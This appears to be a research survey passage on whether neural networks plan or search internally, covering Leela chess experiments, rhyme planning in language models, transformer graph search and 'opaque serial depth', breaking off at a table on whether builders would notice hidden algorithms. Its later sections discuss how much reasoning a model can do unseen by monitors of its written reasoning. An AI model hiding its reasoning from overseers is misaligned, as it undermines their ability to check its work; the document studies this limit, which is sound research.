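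How much a future move mattered depended on which squares the moves in the line landed on. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece the solver had just moved and the solver then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and very little when the solver recaptured on the square of the opponent's reply. Cruz found much the same ordering later in the line, for example over the third, fourth and fifth moves. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the others.

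Cruz couldn't determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A head that does the same job at several points in a line looks like a reusable step in an algorithm. But there is no obvious reason for a general search to use one head for checkmates and another for everything else.

### Does Leela compare moves?

To test whether Leela compares alternative moves, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it was likely to play either of two first moves, A or B, each with a fairly clear continuation. Only about 600 of the 4 million puzzles on Lichess met all the conditions. Corrupting the landing square of B's follow-up often made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa.

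A search would produce this result, but so would much simpler mechanisms. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score tends to make A more probable. The experiment is good evidence that each move's score depends on its own continuation, but it doesn't show that the network compares the two continuations before turning the scores into probabilities. L12H12 seemed to carry information separately within each line. Some of the groups were also small, with as few as 36 puzzles.

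In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in BT4, a newer Leela network. They split its computation into sparse features and, for each of the two moves it rated highest, listed the 100 features that most affected that move. On average, only 7 per cent of the features on either list appeared on both. When BT4 rated one move much higher than the other, the overlap fell to less than 2 per cent. Switching off a feature also affected others on the same list much more than those on the other list.

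Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and it suggests that the network processes several candidate moves at once, largely independently. However, the output layer scores each move from its start and end squares, so some of this independence comes from the design. Nobody has found anything in Leela comparable to the competing routes that suppressed each other in the Sokoban network.

One of the researchers' examples is hard to reconcile with a systematic search. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred an ordinary pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. BT4 did take account of which squares Black was defending, because the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 per cent when the researchers edited the activations as if a black rook protected h7.

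White's own pawn on g2 seems to have caused the problem, although it played no part in the mate. Removing it from the board raised the queen move to 91.7 per cent, and switching off the feature that detected the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn led the network to give too much weight to defence. A search that looked one move ahead at every legal move would have found the mate even with the pawn there.

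### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues found a similar bias towards caution in the network that Jenner's team had studied. They adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In a tournament between these cut-off versions, the rating rose slowly from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, then quickly to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (These ratings aren't on the Lichess scale.)

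In many puzzles, however, the network ranked the right move first after some layer but not in its final output. They collected 8,648 such puzzles, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In one, Black can win material by sacrificing a rook on g4. The network gave this move a probability of 88 per cent after layer 10 and 61 per cent after layer 13, but 12 per cent in the final output, behind two rook moves that sacrificed nothing.

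Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed. Corrupting the landing square of the follow-up move still had an unusually large effect. Probes identified the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. By the researchers' own criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles they could test by patching.

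It is less certain that look-ahead found the solutions. More than three-quarters of the right moves were captures, and a similar share were checks. Early layers tend to favour captures, so a crude rule could sometimes have ranked the right move first by accident. The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one important connection in attention head L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections did so in only 9.8 per cent. Cutting the important connection together with a similar one in another head did so in 44.4 per cent. These are minimum estimates of how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes, but many solutions may not have depended on it.

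In 97.0 per cent of the lost puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose. The researchers got these estimates by making each move and running the network again on the new position. A coded search could use them, but Leela doesn't have them when it chooses a move in a single pass. On the original position, the average win estimate was only 21.6 per cent for the lost puzzles, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved ones. In the example with the rook, the estimate was 4.5 per cent before the sacrifice and 97.9 per cent after it.

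### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to a learned preference for safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the lost puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

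To test whether this caused the mistakes, they steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network newly solved 519 and failed on 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

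The steering is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes. It doesn't prove that the network had already worked out each solution, because with the same change the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in which the right move had not ranked first at any layer. Tactical puzzles usually reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive should help even when it hasn't already found the solution.

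The training target doesn't explain the preference for the wrong move either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the lost puzzles through the search used in training, and it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Leela had probably never been trained on these positions, and cautious play is sensible in most of the positions it was trained on.

In at least some positions, look-ahead inside Leela favours the right move, but the last layer overrides it. This matters beyond chess because it shows that a network can run an algorithm without acting on its answer. Researchers who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move, and anyone who judged the network only by its moves would have underestimated what it can compute.

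### How far this is from a tree search

A small amount of coded search corrects most of these mistakes. The researchers selected 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong on its own. With a limit of 8 positions per search, the full engine found the right first move in 53.7 per cent of them. This rose to 78.3 per cent with a limit of 32 positions and 97.8 per cent with 800. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which a dependable internal tree search should rarely miss.

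There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead along a forcing line and that this affects its move. No experiment has found a general tree search, and the evidence that Leela compares one line with another is much weaker, because scoring each move separately could produce the same results.

The critic who tested Leela on composed problems also suggested training it briefly on help-mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. This would test how well Leela's methods carry over to a new goal, but even a quick improvement would be hard to interpret. The member of the look-ahead team expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than an untrained network, mostly because it already knows so many patterns.

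## Do language models plan what they will say?

Looking ahead helps a chess network because the value of a move depends on what follows it. Training seems to give a language model much less reason to look ahead. At each position in a text, the model predicts the next token. The training program scores the prediction, then continues with the real text, whatever the model predicted. Suppose the text reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant." A model that predicts "a" instead of "an" is penalized slightly at that point, but it never has to continue the sentence from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that this practice, known as teacher forcing, may reduce the pressure to plan.

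Before Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's internal computations, they similarly guessed that it wrote rhyming verse word by word, without much forethought.

### Preparing for later words

Training does give a transformer some incentive to prepare, because later positions can read the activations of earlier ones. The total loss adds up the losses from every position, so the signal that adjusts the activations at the third position, h₃, is

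∂L₃/∂h₃ + ∂L₄/∂h₃ + ∂L₅/∂h₃ + …

L₃ is the loss on the prediction made at that position, and L₄, L₅ and so on are the losses at later positions. The first term rewards activations that help predict the next token, and the rest reward activations that help predict later ones.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. Myopic training ignores how the computation at each position affects predictions at later positions, so it doesn't reward pre-caching.

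The first experiment used an artificial task in which some answers were the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this well if each position computes the sine for its own number in the first layer and a later position adds up the results in the second. The earlier positions don't need these sines for their own answers. Models with ordinary training learned this method and made very small errors. Myopic models did little better than a model that always answers zero.

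On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A myopic version of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for the normal version, so the normal version gave the right token about 13 per cent more probability on average. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs seem to provide most of the benefit of reading them. But the benefit of pre-caching grew with model size in another family of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights.

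*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the normal ones 2.53, a difference large enough to double the probability given to the right token. Their method blocked more of the training signal than Wu and colleagues' did, which may partly explain the larger gap.

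Pre-caching isn't necessarily planning. In the artificial task, the network stores an intermediate result without choosing anything it will later say. Rofin and colleagues also examined features in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. Features that mainly affected later tokens were less useful for predicting the next few tokens than features that mainly affected the very next token. The researchers take this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs rather than planning.

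That result is an average over ordinary text, where most models seem to hold little information about distant words. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in general text, and the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. *ParaScopes* (2025) likens the information Llama 3.2 3B holds about its next paragraph to looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), models writing out their reasoning also have limited foresight, except in tasks where the steps follow a regular pattern. Rhyming verse is a better place to look for planning, because the first line restricts a word that the model won't write until the end of the second.

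### A rabbit at the line break

In the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Anthropic's researchers also gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". These promoted "rabbit" when Claude reached the last word. If Claude had been improvising, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have combined at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit".

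The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too. A comparison leads naturally to a starving rabbit but not to a habit, and the researchers found that the "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons when Claude chose the word "like". They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding the word "green" at different points in the text, which changed the final word only when done at the line break.

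To test this more widely, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the new word but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

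The 70 per cent figure measures how often Claude follows a plan that someone else inserted. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may not have planned the others, or their tool may have missed the features. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also plans to end this couplet with "rabbit". That result came from a tool that translates activations into sentences. Like a probe, this tool doesn't show that the model uses the word.

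### Forward and backward planning

In forward planning, a model represents a word it will produce later, and the representation helps cause that word to appear. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. Claude did both when it wrote the carrot couplet.

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But "is" would probably have come after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so there is no sign of backward planning.

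To write "an accountant", a model has to choose the article before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. At the word before the article, they found features for the planned noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

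Boosting the planning features, such as "accountant", had much less effect when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed. The planning features therefore seem to influence the output partly through separate features for choosing an article, rather than only by pushing it towards "an" directly.

Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could also compute how many dogs remained in a simple arithmetic problem and still write "there are 1 dog". Computing the number did not ensure that they chose the right verb before it.

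### Changing the rhyme in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They wrote steering directions for ten groups of rhymes by comparing average activations. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, for example, they calculated

1.5 × (average for first lines ending in "-ight" − average for first lines ending in "-ing")

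and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, Gemma2 9B had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model managed to rhyme without steering.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to complete the line without the first one, so nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. If the earlier words in the line had been leading to a particular sound, the model should still produce that sound more often than chance. All 23 models did so. Steered lines led to their new rhymes about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original ones.

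Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered a model at the question mark from a noun that needs "an" to one that needs "a", the article changed as well as the noun. They conclude that every model they tested plans in this way, though the effect is weaker in small models.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in couplets written by Qwen-3 models. In their reconstruction, the larger models write the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the end of a line of verse cause the model to look back at the first line and copy features for its rhyme. The model then picks a word that fits.

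To test this, the researchers steered the models towards a new rhyme by weakening the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and adding those of another couplet's rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming, so there was some forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the steered line's wording made that rhyme no more likely than the original line's wording did.

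There were a few exceptions. In some couplets, the largest model had a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night", which suggests it planned that short phrase. When Hanna and Ameisen added features like this one to ordinary stories, larger models adjusted the preceding words to suit the new word more often than smaller ones did, but the effect was sensitive to the strength of the steering.

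### Readable plans that models don't use

Ma and Rui studied where models keep information about the rhyme. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break or at the first token after it. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the largest difference in accuracy between the two positions grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models had a clear difference.

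That evidence suggests that plans at the line break become more common as models grow, but a position can contain the rhyme simply because it has gathered information from earlier words. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching on pairs of prompts whose first lines ended differently, such as with "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the model switched rhymes. The table gives the results of replacing the activations in every layer at a single position.

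| Model | Switched after replacing the last word (%) | Switched after replacing the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B made much use of what it stored at the line break. The others kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with. In Gemma-3 27B, the influence on the rhyme moved from that word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Replacing a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions, and Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads.

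The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, and the researchers counted only the final rhyme. The results are therefore good evidence about where forward planning happens but provide little information about backward planning.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Their result for Gemma3 27B matches what Ma and Rui found.

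Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether changing the last word's activations counts as changing a plan. If someone edited a prompt to end with "night" instead of "wing", the rhyme would change, and nobody would call that interfering with a plan. Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, where it may have acted much like editing the prompt. A representation of the rhyme at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have put that information there.

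The methods also change different things. An average difference between groups of lines can include anything that distinguishes the groups, such as which word ends each line. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that an automatic rule identified as rhyme features, and they say the rule missed many, so their steering may have been too incomplete to produce a well-prepared line.

Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning was also harder to pass than Maar and colleagues' test. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line led to its rhyme more often than chance, and a few words near the end could be enough for that. In one of their examples, Gemma2 9B was likely to finish a line with "every trick" before steering and "sun and rain" after it. Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" is already a likely next word. Hanna and Ameisen compared the steered line with the original while still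 steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small advantage of the steered line.

A stricter definition of planning doesn't solve every problem. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as planning only if it represents a later token. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between and prevent the later token from appearing. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed this test.

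The same model did pass on some programming tasks. In one, suppressing a feature for the number 2 made it write an incorrect calculation instead of a formula containing "n+2". But the earliest feature responsible was in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions, and the model probably hadn't chosen a formula by that point. Suppressing the feature may instead have damaged the model's reading of the task.

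Models commonly choose a few words to prepare for a rhyme, but evidence for a plan that shapes a whole line from the start is much rarer. The clearest example is still Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the line break and Llama 70B doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that most reduce the training loss. They also expect more pressure to plan when a model trains by reinforcement on text it has written itself, because it then has to continue from its own bad beginnings. None of these experiments tests that prediction directly.

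### Are two candidates a search?

When "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, Claude has two candidates for the same place in the text, and suppressing one lets the other take over. This resembles the start of a search, but it could also be the ordinary ranking of possible words that a language model produces on every pass, except done several words early.

A search would have to evaluate the candidates, for instance by checking how easily a sensible line could lead to each one. Nobody has shown that Claude does this. The word "carrot" in the first line could make "rabbit" more likely by association alone. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers watched competing routes grow, run into walls and suppress one another.

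Rhyme planning meets the definition of look-ahead, because a future word influences the present one. It is also retargetable to a small extent, since Claude can end a line with "green" when researchers insert that goal. But it takes only a few words to get there, and a habit of writing comparisons before animals would account for some of the behavior.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) similarly distinguishes representing a possible future from deliberating, which means choosing by comparing several outcomes. He tested for the first by training a probe to read the path a language model had not chosen in simple worlds described in text. The probe was right about both members of a matched pair only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for a method that used just the text and the model's choice. A later version, which controlled for more of the clues a probe could exploit, scored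 52.1 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Sion points out that the model may still have represented the unchosen paths in a way his probes didn't find.

The experiments also exposed a problem with using probes to look for rejected candidates. If there are only a few options, a probe that can identify the chosen one may also identify the others by elimination, even if the model never represented them. The rhyme experiment avoids this problem, because the researchers found separate features for "habit" and could change the line by suppressing "rabbit". To test whether the model compares candidates, researchers would also have to make one harder to reach without weakening its association with the first line. For example, the prompt could require the second line to open with words that grammatically fit "habit" but not "rabbit". If "habit" then became the stronger candidate at the line break,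 before Claude had written any of the second line, there would be some reason to think that it evaluates where each candidate leads.

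## How much search fits inside a single pass?

A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side allow about 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 possible lines of play. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has only 15 layers. If each layer examined one line, a single pass would cover 15 of them.

This comparison understates what a single pass can compute, because each layer can do many computations in parallel. The number of layers limits only how many steps can happen in sequence, each using the results of earlier ones.

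### Steps in a row and steps side by side

Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three, because the additions within each step can happen at once (four, then two, then one). In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this idea to measure how much step-by-step work a model can do without showing it. They break the model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, then count the operations in the longest chain where each needs the previous result. The count restarts whenever the model produces something people can read, such as a word. For Gemma 3 27B, this opaque serial depth is at most 11,662.

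Most of those operations belong to long sums, so the model can't make anything like 11,662 decisions in a row. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂d + log₂S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations at each position, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling d adds only 240 to the depth, while doubling L adds 5,160.

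Some kinds of planning seem to need many steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes: if a widely believed conjecture is true, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't set a definite limit on what a particular network can do with a small problem.

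### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues showed how a small network works within a fixed number of layers. They trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the connections in a tree, then names a goal and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

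At a fork, nothing nearby shows which branch leads to the goal, so the network works backwards from the goal, a method called backward chaining. Suppose the network is at node 1, the goal is node 9, and the tree contains the connections 1→2, 2→4 and 4→9. The first layer stores each node's parent with that node. The second layer looks up the parent of 9 and finds 4, the third looks up the parent of 4 and finds 2, and the fourth looks up the parent of 2 and finds 1. The next step from 1 is therefore 2. With six layers, the network can do at most five of these lookups.

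To test this account, the researchers replaced an attention head's output on one tree with its output on another tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only passes on the name of that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well after the swap.

When the goal is further away, the network runs several backward chains at once from different nodes. It stores them at input positions it no longer uses, and the last layers join chains that overlap. Interfering with the stored chains had almost no effect when the goal was within five steps but a large effect beyond that. The network also has a fallback rule that favours neighbouring nodes with children of their own over dead ends.

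This is a step-by-step algorithm that nobody wrote, but it is only loosely a search. Every node in a tree has one parent, so following a chain backwards never requires choosing between alternatives.

### Doubling the distance

A network can also cover more than one step per layer. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, one person has to follow the clues in order. But if a helper stands at every location, each helper can ask the one at the next location where the clue there leads, and then they all know the location two clues ahead. Each can then ask the helper at that location, who also knows the location two clues ahead, and so learn the location four clues ahead. Another round of questions extends this to eight.

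*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers learn something similar. The networks received a graph of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path from start to goal. Nodes could have several parents, so the graph branched in both directions. For each node, the network keeps a set of other nodes reachable from it. If node 1's set contains 3 and node 3's set contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to node 1's set. The sets can double in size at every layer. The researchers' method detected this merging in almost all the examples they analysed from well-trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

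Whether a network learned the algorithm depended heavily on its training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly at longer distances. When the researchers made short and long distances equally common, a six-layer network became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Another network, trained on distances up to 12, could handle distances of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

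Larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger networks did not help. For eight-layer networks, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. All these networks were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how far this kind of doubling can reach. They show that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look

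1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead. That makes 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. In the six-layer case, the first layer records the connections and the second finds each node's immediate neighbours. The next three layers double the distance from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the last layer uses the result to choose a move. The move itself adds the ninth step.

If an unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within that distance, the network moves there. Otherwise it follows depth-first search, which moves to any unvisited neighbour and backtracks when there are none left. The look-ahead gives only a yes or no for each neighbour, so the network may not take the shortest route.

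Ma and Sojoudi chose these weights by hand and don't show that training would find them. Their construction also lets each position read later positions, which standard language models can't do. The network has to get wider as the graph gets larger.

Their theorem about training covers a simpler case, a two-layer network that writes out its search one move at a time, without the longer look-ahead. The first layer is fixed, and training adjusts only part of the second. Every training example shows a depth-first search of the same small graph, in which a corridor leads to a hub with several dead ends. The search enters each dead end, returns to the hub and finally goes back along the corridor. Only the node labels change, and the data include every possible relabelling. The network learns a rule that works on any graph with the same number of nodes. This is impressive generalisation, although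 the training data demonstrate every kind of move the search needs, including when to turn back.

### Finding a strategy and running it

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied what happens without such help. Their graphs are stars, with several branches of equal length running out from a central node. The model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at the target. The researchers shuffle the connections and the node labels, so the branches all look alike from the centre. With branches of five nodes, the model has to trace five connections back from the target to find the answer.

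They trained each model on branches of a single length, with only the final answer as the target. A model that traces four of the five connections still has to guess, so training doesn't reward a partly built strategy. Hubinger and colleagues had worried about this obstacle to learning search.

Because guessing is easier with fewer branches, the researchers measured skill as

(accuracy − 1/b) / (1 − 1/b)

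where b is the number of branches. With five branches, guessing is right 20 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 60 per cent is a skill of 0.5. A model passed at a given length if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
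| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o is enormously larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million weights, but it managed only two more steps. The larger models did much better with ten branches, which suggests that scale helped more with breadth than with depth. The small transformer still couldn't reach four steps with 16 or 32 layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain its failure.

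The way the models learned suggests that the solution was hard to discover during training. They first learned to name any neighbour of the central node, which is no better than guessing a branch. Then they either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer failed, it memorised its training graphs instead.

Models that had found a strategy could often use it on longer problems than they had been trained on. The best models trained only on five-step problems beat guessing on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. There was also a limit to how far models could extend the strategy. On problems longer than those in its training, 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, as though it had worked back from the target but stopped too soon.

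Xu and colleagues also taught the strategy explicitly, by training language models to write out the path back from the target. The models solved 20-step problems after about 20 training updates. In another experiment, they taught the small transformer to write the path and then gradually removed the written steps. With two branches, it could then do six steps internally, twice as many as when it was trained only on final answers. It still failed beyond three steps when there were more branches.

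This explains much of the disagreement with Saparov and colleagues, whose networks handled far longer distances. Their training mixed easy and hard problems, so a network could learn a short search first and extend it. Ordinary training data also contain problems of many lengths, often with useful clues along the way. The ceiling of five to seven steps therefore shows how hard it is to discover a strategy from final answers alone, but does not establish a general limit on language models. The GPT-4o result also comes from only 100 training examples, although more data did not remove the limit in the open models. GPT-5.4 had no training on the task, so fine-tuning might take it further.

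### Loops and written steps

Recurrence, which the Sokoban agent relies on, removes the fixed limit. A looped transformer reuses its layers within a single answer. Running 60 layers twice allows the same depth as running 120 layers once, and each extra loop adds more. Some experimental language models feed their final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, 1,000 such steps would raise the 60-layer model's opaque depth from 5,160 to about 5 million.

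Written reasoning also lets a model take as many steps as it needs, but each step passes through text, so the opaque depth stays at 5,160 however long the reasoning gets. Each pass can be quite simple. The 2025 paper *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* gives weights that let a one-layer transformer follow a path through a tree of any depth by outputting one node at a time.

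A network can learn such a search from reward alone. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that explores a hidden tree and earns a reward only when it finds the goal. They prove that training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep produces depth-first search, which also works on deeper trees. One attention head tracks the moves the agent has already tried, and another detects dead ends and makes the agent backtrack. The researchers decided in advance what information each head could use, but never showed the agent an example of a search. The search runs over many moves and uses the record of past moves as its memory, so it doesn't have to fit inside a single pass.

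A model with room to search can still search badly. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that on a similar task, the language model Qwen3-8B did about as well as choosing at random among unvisited places. It did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. Fine-tuning on records of good searches improved its performance. Saparov and colleagues' small networks also struggled with large graphs when they could write down their steps, although three or four layers were enough for each step.

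Search that a model writes out is easier to inspect only to the extent that the text reflects the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the text to be fairly readable because language models first learn to imitate human writing, but training for correct answers can make their text less like it. Sheffield and colleagues want to calculate a model's depth before training, so their measure counts written reasoning as readable even if training later garbles it. A low depth therefore means that the model can do only limited work between words, but it doesn't guarantee that the words describe that work.

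Opaque depth can vary greatly depending on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many words at once and revises them over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is up to 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and up to 28.6 times if they can't.

Depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. Sheffield and colleagues put every open model that reasons in text at a depth of 17,000 or less. Companies keep the designs of many other models secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is consistent with Astra being two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. Astra's written reasoning is much less useful for monitoring than that of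 earlier OpenAI models, but nobody outside the company knows whether extra depth is the reason.

### What a single pass leaves room for

A single pass cannot fit anything like AlphaZero's coded search, which runs the full network once for each of hundreds of positions.

Examining every line in parallel would need too much space. In the graph experiments, the input lists every node, so the network has a place to store results for each one. A chess position doesn't list the positions that might follow, so the network would have to work them out and store them separately. Leela's attention heads compute about 1.5 million numbers for each position, which is fewer than two for each of the 810,000 lines.

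A narrower search could fit within the limits on depth. If a heuristic picked three promising moves at each turn, only 81 lines would remain after four turns. A network might process those in parallel and use a few more layers to compare the outcomes, though nobody has found such a search in Leela. Shorter look-ahead, such as choosing a rhyme a few words early, needs far fewer steps.

Developers could also move more search into a single pass without changing the network's design. The small transformer learned to do some of its written steps internally as they were removed one by one. Training a language model to reach the same answers with less writing could have a similar effect, though its layers would still limit how much search fits in one pass.

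## Would the builders notice?

The more computation a model does between one word and the next, the less its builders learn from reading what it writes. They have to infer an internal algorithm from the model's behaviour or find it in the activations. The table shows how researchers discovered five known cases. The delay is the time between the first published report of the behaviour and the first detailed account of the structure behind it.

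| Algorithm | What first raised suspicion | Who found the structure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
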